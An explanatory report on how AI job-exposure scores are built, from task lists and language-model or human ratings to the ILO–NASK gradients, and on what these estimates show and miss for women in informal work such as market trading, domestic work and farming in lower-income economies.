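# AI exposure of women in informal work in lower-income economies: what the standard estimates measure and miss

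## What is informal work, and what does it mean for a job to be exposed to AI?

AI exposure is the extent to which AI could technically do or change the tasks that make up a job. Economists usually estimate it by scoring the tasks listed for each occupation and then counting the people who work in that occupation. This method suits economies where most people have an employer, a job title and a payslip. In lower-income economies, meaning those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, most working women have no formal job. They sell in markets, farm, sew at home, cook and clean in other people's houses, or help in a relative's business without pay. Labour statisticians call this informal employment.

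### Informal jobs and informal businesses

The current definition of informal work dates from 2023, when the 21st International Conference of Labour Statisticians adopted new standards. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, convenes these conferences so that countries count workers in the same way. According to People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment*, the standard treats a job as informal when labour law, the tax system and social protection do not effectively cover it, either because the law leaves it out or because the law is not applied. For example, a cook in a registered restaurant may have a statutory right to sick pay, but her job is informal if the owner keeps her off the books and would replace her the first week she fell ill.

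Informal jobs are therefore different from informal businesses. An informal business is, roughly, one that its owner has never registered. Many informal workers run such a business or help in one, but registered firms and governments also employ people informally. People Matters reports that more than half of public sector jobs in Timor-Leste and Cambodia are informal.

According to WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for women in informal employment, how statisticians classify a job as formal or informal depends on the worker's status in employment. For an employee, they look at whether the employer in practice pays social contributions and grants leave. For an own-account worker, meaning a self-employed person with no regular employees, they look at the business, so the owner of an unregistered stall has an informal job. A contributing family worker, who works in a relative's business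 or farm, usually without pay, is informal almost by default. People Matters reports that nearly all such workers hold informal jobs in most of the countries the ILO studied.

Informal workers can still pay taxes. WIEGO's *Annual Report 2024-2025* describes a 2022 survey of 2,700 informal enterprises in Accra, Ghana, whose operators paid a range of local fees and levies. These took a larger share of income from the traders who earned least.

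### The work women do

A large part of informal employment in towns falls into the four groups listed in WIEGO's *What You Need to Know About the Informal Economy*: domestic workers, home-based workers, street vendors and market traders, and waste pickers. The traders are mostly own-account workers. According to WIEGO's *Counting the World's Informal Workers*, own-account workers make up 55.5 per cent of informal employment in low-income countries, compared with 46.6 per cent worldwide.

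Home-based workers make goods in or around their own homes. A seamstress may sell her own dresses or sew pieces for a contractor who pays by the item. She has much more control over prices and designs when she sells her own. Some home-based workers already do part of their business by phone. The World Economic Forum article *How AI is reshaping the future of informal work* mentions a tailor in Accra who takes custom orders by voice note.

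Paid domestic work is the best counted of these occupations, thanks to an ILO report of October 2026. According to Global Issues' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026), about 80 million people did such work in 2025, 66.5 million of them informally. Women were 77.2 per cent of the total. In Africa, 93.3 per cent of domestic workers were informal. Informal domestic workers' pay is low even for informal work, averaging 48.7 per cent of the monthly wage of other employees. More than a third of all domestic workers work at least 49 hours a week, while others work short hours in several households.

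In rural areas, informal work is mostly farming and handling food. Agriculture accounts for about a third of informal jobs worldwide, according to People Matters. The IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, finds that women make up between 28 and 45 per cent of the agribusiness workforce, mostly in informal and lower-skilled jobs. Much farm work is also family work. Contributing family work makes up 14.4 per cent of women's employment and 6.1 per cent of men's, according to Altiorem's *World of work series*, a summary of the ILO's 2026 report on employment trends. Caring for children and relatives leads more women into this work. Women with care duties are 3.9 percentage points more likely than other women to be contributing family workers, according to *Women and the economy*, an ILO brief by Carrillo, Golin, Limani and colleagues (2025) that uses data from 85 countries.

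### Are women more likely than men to work informally?

Worldwide, employed women are slightly less likely than employed men to work informally. Moreno (2025), in *Women Earn Half of Men's Labour Income Worldwide*, reports ILO figures of 56 per cent for women and 59 per cent for men. With 1.4 billion women in employment, nearly 800 million women work informally. WIEGO attributes the global pattern largely to a few populous countries, including China and Russia, where women's rate is well below men's. Women have the higher rate in 56 per cent of countries, most of them poor.

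The table compares income groups across three successive ILO releases. The 2019 figures are those WIEGO reproduces, the 2024 gaps come from Carrillo and colleagues, and the most recent gaps come from Moreno's account of the ILO's 2025 analysis. A positive gap means that women are more likely than men to work informally.

| Country income group | Women, 2019 | Men, 2019 | Gap, 2019 (points) | Gap, 2024 (points) | Gap, 2025 analysis (points) |
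|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92.1% | 86.7% | +5.4 | +4.9 | +4.7 |
| Lower-middle | 81.4% | 81.7% | −0.3 | +2.3 | +4.6 |
| Upper-middle | 48.6% | 50.6% | −2.0 | about −2 | not reported |
| High | 15.3% | 16.3% | −1.0 | about −2 | not reported |
| World | 55.2% | 60.2% | −5.0 | −5 | −3 |

In low-income countries, the gap between women's and men's rates of informal work is about five percentage points in every release. The figure for lower-middle-income countries is much less reliable, moving from nothing to 4.6 points in a few years. Some of that change may be real, but the ILO estimates values for countries without a recent survey, and each release brings new data and new estimates, so figures from different releases are not a clean time series. Women in lower-middle-income countries are at least about as likely as men to work informally, and probably more so.

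Other counts for the poorest countries agree. In the least developed countries, a United Nations category that overlaps heavily with the low-income group, 93.8 per cent of employed women and 86.4 per cent of employed men worked informally in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment*. In sub-Saharan Africa the figures were 91.4 and 86.0 per cent. The share for both sexes together in the least developed countries has changed little, from 90.0 per cent in 2015 to 88.6 per cent in 2025, according to the Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

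These are all shares of employed people, and fewer women than men count as employed. In 2024, 46.4 per cent of working-age women did, against 69.5 per cent of men, according to Carrillo and colleagues. The table leaves out women whose work the surveys miss entirely.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

A woman owns a business selling cloth from a stall in one of Accra's markets. She has no employees and has never registered the business, which makes her an own-account worker in informal employment. She is a hypothetical example, but her problems are ones that other traders in the city have described. A dried-fish seller told WIEGO that her market has no electricity or water, and that the traders find and pay their own guards. A second-hand shoe seller said that high taxes and bank interest limit how much stock he can buy.

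Labour economists treat a job like hers as a bundle of tasks. A new technology takes over or alters particular tasks, and what happens to the job depends on how many it affects and how much the others matter. The table shows an ordinary day for her, with a rough judgement of what an AI assistant on a phone could contribute. The assistant uses generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video.

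| What she does | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|
| Visits the wholesaler, handles the cloth and chooses stock | A little: suggest patterns that are selling elsewhere |
| Bargains over price and over time to pay | Some: compare prices, rehearse the sums |
| Gets the bales to the stall, hangs and folds the display | Nothing |
| Pays the market fee and her share of the guard's wage | Very little: note the payment |
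| Draws in customers, advises on cloth for a wedding or funeral, haggles | Some: translate, propose colours |
| Measures and cuts | Nothing |
| Decides who may take cloth now and pay later | Some: keep the list of debts, though she must judge who will pay |
| Answers messages and sends pictures of new stock | Nearly all |
| Adds up the takings and works out the profit | Nearly all |
| Minds a small child at the stall | Nothing |

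An AI assistant could do two of the trader's ten tasks almost entirely, but those are not the tasks that earn her living. Customers buy from her because the cloth is good, the price is fair and she lets them pay later. The assistant might also add to her tasks rather than replace them. WIEGO observes that most small businesses in Africa keep few financial records, so a trader who starts having her accounts done by phone may be gaining a task she never did before.

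Now suppose the same assistant spreads through the whole cloth trade. A wholesaler's clerk spends her day answering questions about prices and typing up orders. The assistant can do nearly all of that, so the wholesaler may decide he no longer needs a clerk. This is automation, or substitution, in which AI does the tasks in place of a worker. The trader uses the assistant for her messages and sums and has more time for customers. This is augmentation, since she remains central to the work and can do more of it. The work of the woman who carries bales from the lorry to the stalls doesn't change. The assistant affects the three women differently because their jobs are different bundles of tasks.

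Researchers have measured the first two outcomes in real workplaces. An essay from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, describes two studies. In the first, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-service agents, most of them outside the United States, at a large software firm. A generative AI assistant raised the agents' resolution rates by 14 per cent on average, and by 34 per cent among novice and low-skilled agents. In the second, AI voice interviewers did better than human interviewers and displaced them, although the firms then hired and kept more workers in other roles.

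The line between assisting and replacing workers is less firm than these examples suggest. If each agent settles 14 per cent more cases and the number of cases stays the same, the firm needs about 12 per cent fewer agents, so some workers can lose their jobs even though the tool helps every one of them. Whether they do depends on whether cheaper service brings in more customers. Both studies also concern people with an employer who chose the tool and could reorganise the work around it. The cloth trader has no such employer, so the results apply to her only loosely.

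### Exposure, adoption and effect

In research on AI and work, a job's exposure is the extent to which AI could technically do its tasks. It doesn't depend on whether anyone uses AI for those tasks, or on whether the result would be good or bad for the worker. An exposure index lists occupations with an exposure score for each. Clerks have high exposure, carriers have almost none, and traders are in between.

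Adoption is the actual use of the technology. According to the essay from the Center for Global Development, technical capability reaches workers only through firms, regulators, consumers and institutions, which move more slowly than the technology. A trader faces more basic obstacles, including the price of a phone and data, how well the assistant handles her language, and whether she can trust its arithmetic. UN Women reports that less than 29 per cent of women in the least developed countries are online, compared with 41 per cent of men. Adoption can also affect people who do not use the technology themselves. If a rival two stalls away starts taking orders through an assistant, the cloth trader may lose customers.

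Effect means the resulting change in employment, hours or earnings, which can be the opposite of what exposure and adoption would suggest. American banks widely adopted cash machines, which took over a central task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers in the United States kept rising for two decades, according to the Center for Global Development's essay. A high exposure score therefore does not necessarily mean job losses. AI could still be worse for tellers and other workers than cash machines were, because an AI assistant does many things and a cash machine does one.

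In lower-income economies, self-employment is a further reason to keep exposure separate from effect. Carrillo and colleagues put it at 80 per cent of the workforce in low-income countries and 68 per cent in lower-middle-income ones. A self-employed trader has no employer to dismiss her. If AI harms her, she will most likely stay at the stall and earn less, and a study that counts only jobs would record no effect. She has little income to lose, since employed women in low-income countries earn 45.7 cents for every dollar that employed men earn. A wife who serves at her husband's stall as a contributing family worker does much the same tasks as the cloth trader and would get much the same exposure score, but any gain from the AI assistant may go to him.

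Economists can observe AI's adoption and effects only after the fact, and in poor countries they have observed little of either. Forecasts rely heavily on exposure scores because these are already available for almost every country. But the scores are based on descriptions of tasks written for the United States or Poland, or for an international classification meant to fit every country. The cloth trader's score comes from the tasks listed for her occupation, not from observation of her own work. Her score will be too high if the list includes a computerised till and stock records that she does not have, and too low if it omits the messages and the credit she gives, which AI could help with. The central question is whether the scores describe the work she does.

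## How is an occupational exposure score made, and from whose work?

To make an exposure score, researchers choose a list of the tasks in each occupation, judge how far AI could do each task, and combine those judgements into one number. They then use labour force surveys to count the people in each occupation. The cloth trader's score therefore depends on who wrote the task list, who judged the tasks and how researchers combined the judgements.

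### Task lists and averages

Estimates for lower-income economies draw mostly on three lists. O\*NET is the US government's database of the tasks, skills and abilities in each American occupation. ISCO-08 is the international classification that most countries' labour force surveys use, and it includes short task descriptions. Poland's labour ministry keeps a much longer national list. Hurulle and Ekanayake (2026) compare the sizes of the three lists in *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates*, a note for the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia.

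| Task list | Occupations | Tasks | Tasks per occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| O\*NET (United States) | about 900 | about 19,000 | 10 to 30 |
| ISCO-08 (international) | 436 | 3,123 | 4 to 14 |
| Poland's classification | about 2,500 | 29,753 | about 12 on average |

The Polish list has the most detail, but little of it concerns the kinds of work that most women in informal work do. Professionals account for 29 per cent of its tasks. Service and sales workers, farmers, and elementary workers such as cleaners and street vendors together account for less than 12 per cent.

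After scoring an occupation's tasks, researchers take a weighted average of the scores. If the occupation has n tasks with scores s₁ to sₙ, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one, its score is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ. The weights can reflect how important each task is or how long it takes. Without information on either, every task gets the same weight.

An occupation's average exposure score hides how exposure is spread across its tasks, which matters a good deal in economic theory. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard task model treats the tasks in a product as complements, so a car factory that welds the chassis but skips the brakes can't sell the car. An occupation averaging 0.35 might be one where AI could do about a third of every task, or one where AI could do a few tasks entirely and someone would still have to do the rest.

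### Indices built on American tasks

The older indices still used in most studies draw on O\*NET. Felten, Raj and Seamans began publishing theirs in 2018, and it scores abilities instead of tasks. According to the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), they took assessments of progress in AI applications, such as image recognition and language modelling, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, how closely each application related to each ability listed in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension or arm–hand steadiness. An occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities close to what AI does.

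Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, in a 2023 study led from OpenAI, scored tasks directly by asking whether access to a large language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering quality. Both people and GPT-4 answered. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose model is enough, ½ if the saving would need additional software or the ability to process images, and 0 if AI could not halve the time (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?*). Answering a customer's message would probably score 1, and keeping stock records through an app linked to the supplier ½. Carrying a bale of cloth would score 0. When combining the scores, the 2023 study gave more weight to the tasks that O\*NET calls core than to the supplemental ones.

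To use these scores abroad, researchers need a crosswalk, a table that matches American occupations to those in another classification. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) cite a Danish study of chatbot use that had to leave out every occupation without a clean match. They also point out that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, who label and check the material AI systems depend on and many of whom are in poorer countries. Hurulle and Ekanayake describe how World Bank researchers applied Felten's index to six South Asian countries, which gives a farmer in Nepal a score that starts from the abilities an American farmer needs. Other researchers match O\*NET to skill surveys from developing countries, or use data from some countries to estimate scores for countries that lack it.

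### The ILO–NASK index

The ILO avoided O\*NET. For its first index, in 2023, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond had GPT-4 score the tasks in ISCO-08. For the second, described in *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), the ILO worked with NASK, a Polish state research institute, and added human judgement. Scores run from 0, for a task generative AI cannot automate, to 1, for a task it could do with no human involved. This is a stricter measure than Eloundou and her co-authors used. If a tool halves the time a clerk spends writing a letter, the task counts as exposed on their measure, but it would score well below 1 on the ILO's scale if the clerk still had to correct the letter.

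Gmyrek and colleagues first had three language models score all 29,753 Polish tasks. All three gave clerical tasks the highest scores, but their scores differed on much else. One model, Gemini Flash 1.5, scored most tasks either below 0.25 or above 0.6. The researchers could not tell which model to trust, so they turned to people.

The research team drew a sample of 2,861 tasks, large enough to represent each of nine broad occupational groups, and recruited 1,640 employed people in Poland through an online research platform. Each person rated 35 tasks from their own broad group on a slider from 0 to 100. The team dropped 105 people who answered "don't know" to most of their tasks. The remaining 1,535 gave 52,558 usable ratings, about 18 for each task.

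These people sometimes rated work they did not know. Service and sales workers include cooks, hairdressers and security guards as well as shop staff, so a hairdresser might have rated a market seller's tasks. For 91.5 per cent of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. Half of all respondents had never used generative AI. Women and men in the same group also gave different scores. Among clerical workers, for example, men rated tasks as easier to automate than women did. Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that women and men may do different tasks within the same occupation, but the index has one score for both.

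A panel of specialists from the ILO, NASK, the Polish labour ministry and partner organisations then reviewed 608 of the tasks. The team chose the specialists for their knowledge of how people work and did not require expertise in building AI, because technologists have often overstated what machines can do in a workplace. The team notes, for example, that earlier forecasters expected automation to displace many garment workers and underestimated how hard it is for a machine to stitch soft fabric.

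The specialists lowered the scores of most manual tasks. For instance, they cut the score of one welding task to 0.05 from the 0.43 that Polish workers had given it. They raised the scores of some paperwork, including drawing up a household budget, which went from 0.37 to 0.64. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 then compared the workers' and specialists' scores for each task, and each model proposed a final score. The team averaged the two models' proposals, which correlated at 0.96. For the 2,253 tasks that the specialists had not seen, the models based their proposals on the corrected scores of similar tasks.

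In the final step, Gmyrek and colleagues extended these judgements from Polish tasks to the 3,265 task entries in ISCO-08, the international list. They wrote a prompt that gives a language model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tasks from the Polish sample, plus the 30 tasks closest in meaning to the one being scored, all with their scores. The model then gives the new task a score consistent with these examples. In a test on Polish tasks left out of the prompt, its scores were off by an average of 0.05 to 0.07. The team also reviewed by hand 364 scores that had moved sharply since 2023. A market trader's score in any country therefore comes from a language model that scored a short international description of her occupation, following examples from Polish workers and the specialists who corrected them.

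### How the gradients work

The ILO–NASK index gives every task in an occupation the same weight. It uses the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of each occupation's task scores. A high σ means that AI could do some of the tasks far better than others. Gmyrek and colleagues sort occupations into four exposure gradients and two lower categories.

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ is at least 0.6, and μ − σ is at least 0.5 |
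| Gradient 3 | μ is at least 0.5 but below 0.6 |
| Gradient 2 | μ is at least 0.4 but below 0.5, and μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 1 | μ is below 0.4, and μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Minimal exposure | μ + σ is above 0.4 but below 0.5 |
| Not exposed | everything else |

The ILO counts an occupation as exposed if it falls in any of the four gradients. The table below applies the rules to Gmyrek and colleagues' published scores for occupations common among informal women workers, with data entry clerks and shop supervisors for comparison.

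| Occupation | μ | σ | μ + σ | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerks | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.73 | Gradient 4 |
| Shopkeepers | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.53 | Gradient 2 |
| Stall and market salespersons | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.52 | Gradient 1 |
| Shop supervisors | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.48 | Minimal exposure |
| Street food salespersons | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 | Not exposed |
| Street vendors (excluding food) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Not exposed |
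| Cooks | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.24 | Not exposed |
| Tailors and dressmakers | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not exposed |
| Domestic cleaners and helpers | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.22 | Not exposed |
| Subsistence crop farmers | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.18 | Not exposed |

Data entry clerks have a mean exposure score of 0.70, and subtracting the standard deviation still leaves 0.67, so AI could do nearly all of their tasks to a large extent. Shopkeepers have a moderate mean, but their scores vary enough to put them over the 0.5 line and into gradient 2.

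The cloth trader falls under stall and market salespersons. Their mean score of 0.35 is slightly lower than that of shop supervisors, but they are in gradient 1 solely because their scores vary more. University teachers have a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.12, which add up to 0.49, just short of the cutoff. The ILO therefore counts market traders as exposed to generative AI and university teachers as not exposed. The rule is a defensible way to identify jobs in which AI could do a few tasks well, but it is a poor guide to which of two jobs AI would change more.

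Market traders are so close to the threshold that a change in one task's score could move them across it. Suppose their ISCO-08 description listed eight tasks, one of them scoring 0.60. Lowering that score to 0.50 would reduce both the mean (μ) and the spread (σ), and μ + σ would fall from 0.52 to about 0.49. A change of 0.10 in a task's score is less than twice the model's average error on the Polish test tasks.

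This matters in the fourth step, when researchers multiply by employment. In a hypothetical town with 100 working women (30 stall traders, 20 street vendors, 20 dressmakers, 25 domestic cleaners and five data entry clerks), the index would count 35 women as exposed: the stall traders and the clerks. If the score of one market-selling task fell by 0.10, it would count only the five clerks. Clerks are rare in the poorest countries and traders are common, so this one borderline score affects exposure estimates far more there than in Europe.

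The count also depends on how a survey codes each woman's occupation. A trader who sells cloth from a stall is in gradient 1. If she sold the same cloth while walking through traffic, the survey would probably record her as a street vendor, and the index would count her as not exposed. If she rented a small shop, she would be a shopkeeper in gradient 2. Her dealings with suppliers and customers might hardly differ between these jobs.

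The scores for sewing, cleaning and farming are much less sensitive. With the same spread, domestic cleaners would reach the 0.5 line only if every task score rose by 0.28, and subsistence crop farmers only if every score rose by 0.32.

### Does the index describe rich countries' work?

Lund and colleagues object that O\*NET scores fit other countries poorly because they reflect American assumptions about how employers organise work. A narrower version of this objection applies to the ILO–NASK index. The index contains no American tasks and needs no crosswalk from O\*NET, which Gmyrek and colleagues consider a weak basis for estimates outside rich countries, but the detailed tasks and the people who rated them were Polish.

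Gmyrek and colleagues chose Poland partly because its national list has about ten times as many tasks as ISCO-08 and the labour ministry updates it regularly. Its categories also fit inside those of ISCO-08, so scores can be transferred to ISCO-08 without a crosswalk. They place Poland between the richest economies and the emerging ones, note that its internet access is below Germany's but above Japan's and France's, and take Poland to represent the upper end of what generative AI could automate. This last reason supports using the index as an upper bound, but it doesn't show how far below that bound a country with patchy electricity would be.

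The scores' Polish origins probably make little difference for manual work. Specialists thought Polish workers had rated many manual tasks too high, and lowered those ratings because generative AI cannot handle physical materials. That limit applies equally in Ghana, so specialists from a poorer country would probably have given a seamstress a low score too.

Selling is different because much of it is talk. The survey described generative AI to respondents as a tool that can write text, translate from Polish to English and read text aloud, so someone rating a task such as advising a customer would naturally picture an assistant that speaks good Polish. Lund and colleagues note that language models perform worse in some languages than in others. If a trader bargains in a language the assistant handles badly, a score based on Polish conversation is too high, even as a measure of what is technically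 possible.

The international task list, ISCO-08, is generic. It has one description for all stall and market salespersons, whether they sell cheese in Warsaw or cloth in Accra, and that description can be wrong for both. To test whether the choice of list mattered, Gmyrek and colleagues scored the Polish and international lists separately and found that the scores by occupation correlated at 0.92. This shows that the method is consistent, but the same model used the same Polish examples both times, so the correlation cannot show that the scores fit Ghana.

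Weighting all tasks equally may distort the trader's score more than using Polish raters does. Neither ISCO-08 nor the Polish list records how often people do each task or how much it matters, and Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the cloth trader's messages and accounts each score 0.8 and her other eight tasks each score 0.1, equal weights give a μ of 0.24 and a σ of 0.28. Their sum is 0.52, which puts her in gradient 1. If messages and accounts together take up a twentieth of her working day and the tasks are weighted by time, μ falls to about 0.14 and μ + σ to 0.29, so she is classed as not exposed. O\*NET's importance ratings would allow tasks to be weighted for American jobs, but no comparable source covers market traders in most lower-income economies.

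The index also reflects the time when it was made. Gmyrek and colleagues call their employment estimates a snapshot from the start of 2025. Between the 2023 and 2025 versions, they raised the scores of web developers and financial occupations. They lowered the scores of clerical tasks such as scheduling appointments, after two years of practice had shown how much human effort these still needed. The models used to help score the tasks are now several generations old.

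### How far scoring choices change the results

In 2026, several groups of researchers measured how much exposure estimates depend on the method. They worked mainly with O\*NET, so their figures do not carry over to lower-income economies, but anyone making an index faces the choices they tested.

An occupational exposure score depends partly on which AI model assigns it. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico had three recent models apply the rubric of Eloundou and her co-authors to identical tasks. The highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57 per cent. The estimated effect of AI on employment in American counties was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive, but not significant, with another's. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor,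 2026), Yin reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 per cent, depending on the model.

Models disagree most about jobs like the trader's. Lund and colleagues, drawing on the work of Yin and her co-authors, report that scores were stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work and least stable for supervisors and for occupations that combine mental and physical tasks. Similarly, in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models scored the same 17,951 American tasks and gave different levels of exposure, although they ruled out a similar share of tasks as physically infeasible. The ILO–NASK method reduces such disagreement by giving its models reference scores, though those scores could be wrong.

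Newer models also tend to give higher scores, by about 0.1 per task in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025). If every score in the ILO–NASK index rose by 0.1, market traders would move up to gradient 2, as would shop supervisors, who are currently rated as minimally exposed. Dressmakers, domestic cleaners and subsistence farmers would stay in the lowest category. A uniform rise is unlikely, since better language models do not make physical tasks such as handling cloth easier, but the calculation shows which classifications could change with a small shift in scores.

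Researchers must also decide how much credit to give for software that does not exist yet. In the ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors, 41.4 per cent of tasks need additional software or image capabilities, and each of those tasks scores ½. Mouchel and colleagues tried other values. They also built a new index with seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and made one version that follows how people actually use Anthropic's Claude. The table shows how many American workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

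| Credit for tasks that need more software or image capabilities | Eloundou and co-authors' ratings | New index, no usage data | New index, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The same ratings can therefore yield either 5.5 million or 74.1 million exposed workers. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot settle how much credit to give such tasks, because the answer depends on what the index is for. A government planning for the next year might give none, while one planning school curricula might give full credit. The ILO's scale has no separate class for these tasks, so its raters had to make the same judgement implicitly each time they scored one with the slider.

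Exposure scores also vary with how researchers weight the tasks in an occupation. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi observe that Eloundou and her co-authors gave all core tasks in an occupation equal weight, while researchers at Anthropic asked a language model to estimate how long each task takes. Neither method measures how workers spend their time.

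Usage data record what people do with AI instead of what a rater imagines, but *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows that scores based on them also reflect who uses the platform. Mouchel and colleagues found this effect among low-paid Americans. Under the ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors, 4.7 per cent of the lowest-paid fifth of workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 0.5 per cent under the index fitted to Claude usage. Claude's users are mostly knowledge workers, so fitting the index to their usage lowers the scores of jobs that few of them do, whether or not AI could help with those jobs. An index fitted to the same data would be even less informative about market women in Accra.

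The choice of index can reverse the relationship between exposure and pay. The ILO compared seven indices and found that exposure fell as wages rose in Frey and Osborne's older index of computerisation (a correlation of −0.56) but rose with wages in Felten's (0.54). *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* reports that Michael Webb's index, which compares the wording of AI patents with O\*NET tasks, is almost unrelated to either Felten's or the one by Eloundou and her co-authors. Most of the recent indices give low-paid manual work low exposure scores, but they all focus on language and other cognitive abilities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

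Mouchel and colleagues note a similar limit to their own results. The articles their models used came mostly from business and technology outlets, which cover office work far more than manual work. They advise reading a low score for a physical or low-paid job as a lack of documented uses for AI, not as evidence that the job is safe from change.

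## What do the ILO's estimates say about women in poorer countries?

In May 2025 the ILO used its new index to estimate how many people worldwide work in exposed occupations. According to its *How might generative AI impact different occupations?*, the ILO applied the scores to labour force surveys from more than 140 countries. Gmyrek and colleagues placed 112 of the 436 ISCO-08 occupations in one of the four exposure gradients. Those 112 occupations employ 24 per cent of the world's workers.

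Women are more likely than men to work in the most exposed occupations. Worldwide, 4.7 per cent of employed women and 2.4 per cent of employed men are in gradient 4, the most exposed category, which consists mostly of clerical jobs such as data entry and bookkeeping. In high-income countries the figures are 9.6 and 3.5 per cent. Across all four gradients, 41 per cent of women and 28 per cent of men in high-income countries work in exposed occupations.

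Exposure is much lower in poorer countries, and the difference between women and men is smaller. The ILO's model puts the share of all workers in exposed occupations at 34 per cent in high-income countries, 25 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 20 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income countries. The two middle figures appear in a later paper written jointly with the World Bank, by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), *Disruption without Dividend?*

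Exposed jobs in low-income countries are also mostly in the lower gradients. According to ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI*, gradients 3 and 4 together account for 1.1 per cent of jobs in low-income countries, compared with about 17 per cent in high-income ones. About 11 per cent of jobs in low-income countries are exposed at all, so about a tenth of the exposed jobs there are in the top two gradients. In high-income countries, where about 34 per cent of jobs are exposed, the share is half. The other exposed workers in low-income countries, including market traders, are in gradients 1 and 2, where AI could do some of the tasks but a person would have to do the rest.

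### Counting occupations and counting workers

In March 2026 the ILO published a brief, *Gen AI, occupational segregation and gender equality in the world of work*. According to the ILO's announcement, 29 per cent of female-dominated occupations are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16 per cent of male-dominated ones. The highest exposure categories include 16 per cent of female-dominated occupations and 3 per cent of male-dominated ones.

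These percentages are shares of occupations, so typists and subsistence farmers each count once, however many people do the work. The occupation counts confirm this. People Matters' *Women face higher risks from Gen AI in the workplace, ILO report* gives 82 female-dominated occupations and 89 male-dominated ones, which leaves about 265 mixed ones. About 24 of the female-dominated occupations (29 per cent), 14 of the male-dominated ones (16 per cent) and 74 of the mixed ones (28 per cent) are exposed. These add up to 112, the number of exposed occupations in the 2025 index.

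Female-dominated occupations are almost twice as likely to be exposed as male-dominated ones, but hardly more likely than mixed ones. Male-dominated occupations are the unusual group, with less exposure because so many of them are in construction, manufacturing and manual trades. Female-dominated occupations do stand out from male-dominated ones at the top of the exposure scale, which includes about 13 of the 82 female-dominated occupations (16 per cent) and about three of the 89 male-dominated ones (3 per cent).

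These figures are shares of occupations, not of workers, although a summary on the DevelopmentAid website, credited to the ILO, reports them as "29% of women's jobs at risk compared to 16% of men's". The difference between the two kinds of share is large in a poor country. Suppose 1,000 women work in a rural district: 600 subsistence farmers, 150 stall traders, 120 domestic cleaners, 100 dressmakers, 20 secretaries and 10 payroll clerks. Three of the six occupations (trader, secretary and payroll clerk), or 50 per cent, are exposed, but only 180 of the women, or 18 per cent, work in them. Two of the six (secretary and payroll clerk), or 33 per cent, are in gradients 3 and 4, but they employ only 3 per cent of the women.

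The brief also compares countries, this time by counting workers. In 88 per cent of the countries, a larger share of employed women than of employed men work in exposed occupations. OHS Reps' *ILO Report* gives the number of countries as 84, so women are more exposed in about 74. The 88 per cent figure gives every country the same weight, whatever its population, and includes countries where the gap is small. It shows that the pattern is common, but not how much more exposed women are or how many women it concerns.

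The ILO's announcement gives the share of "jobs" exposed in high-income countries as 41 per cent, against 11 per cent in low-income countries, and People Matters repeats this. The 41 per cent is wrong or at least badly labelled, because it is almost certainly the figure for women. Gmyrek and colleagues reported 41 per cent for women, 28 per cent for men and 34 per cent for all workers, which is consistent with women making up about 46 per cent of the workforce, roughly their share in rich countries. UN News (2025) also reported 34 per cent of jobs when the estimates first came out. In Switzerland, the brief finds more than 40 per cent of women's employment exposed, yet Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler find that only about a third of all workers have exposed jobs. An average of 41 per cent for all workers across the high-income group is therefore hard to believe.

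The 11 per cent for low-income countries is the 2025 figure for all workers, so the correct pair for comparing all workers is 34 and 11 per cent. If the brief meant to compare women with women, its 11 per cent would mean that women in low-income countries are about as exposed as workers there in general. That is plausible, since Gmyrek and colleagues found that the gap in exposure between women and men narrows as countries get poorer.

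### Automation risk by sex and country income

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler provide the fullest comparison by sex that includes low-income countries. Their sample covers 135 countries and 67 per cent of global employment, but only 50 of these countries have survey data with detailed, four-digit occupations. For each of the others, they used the average exposure scores of a similar country that had such data, matched on the mix of broad occupations, internet use, region, income per head and population.

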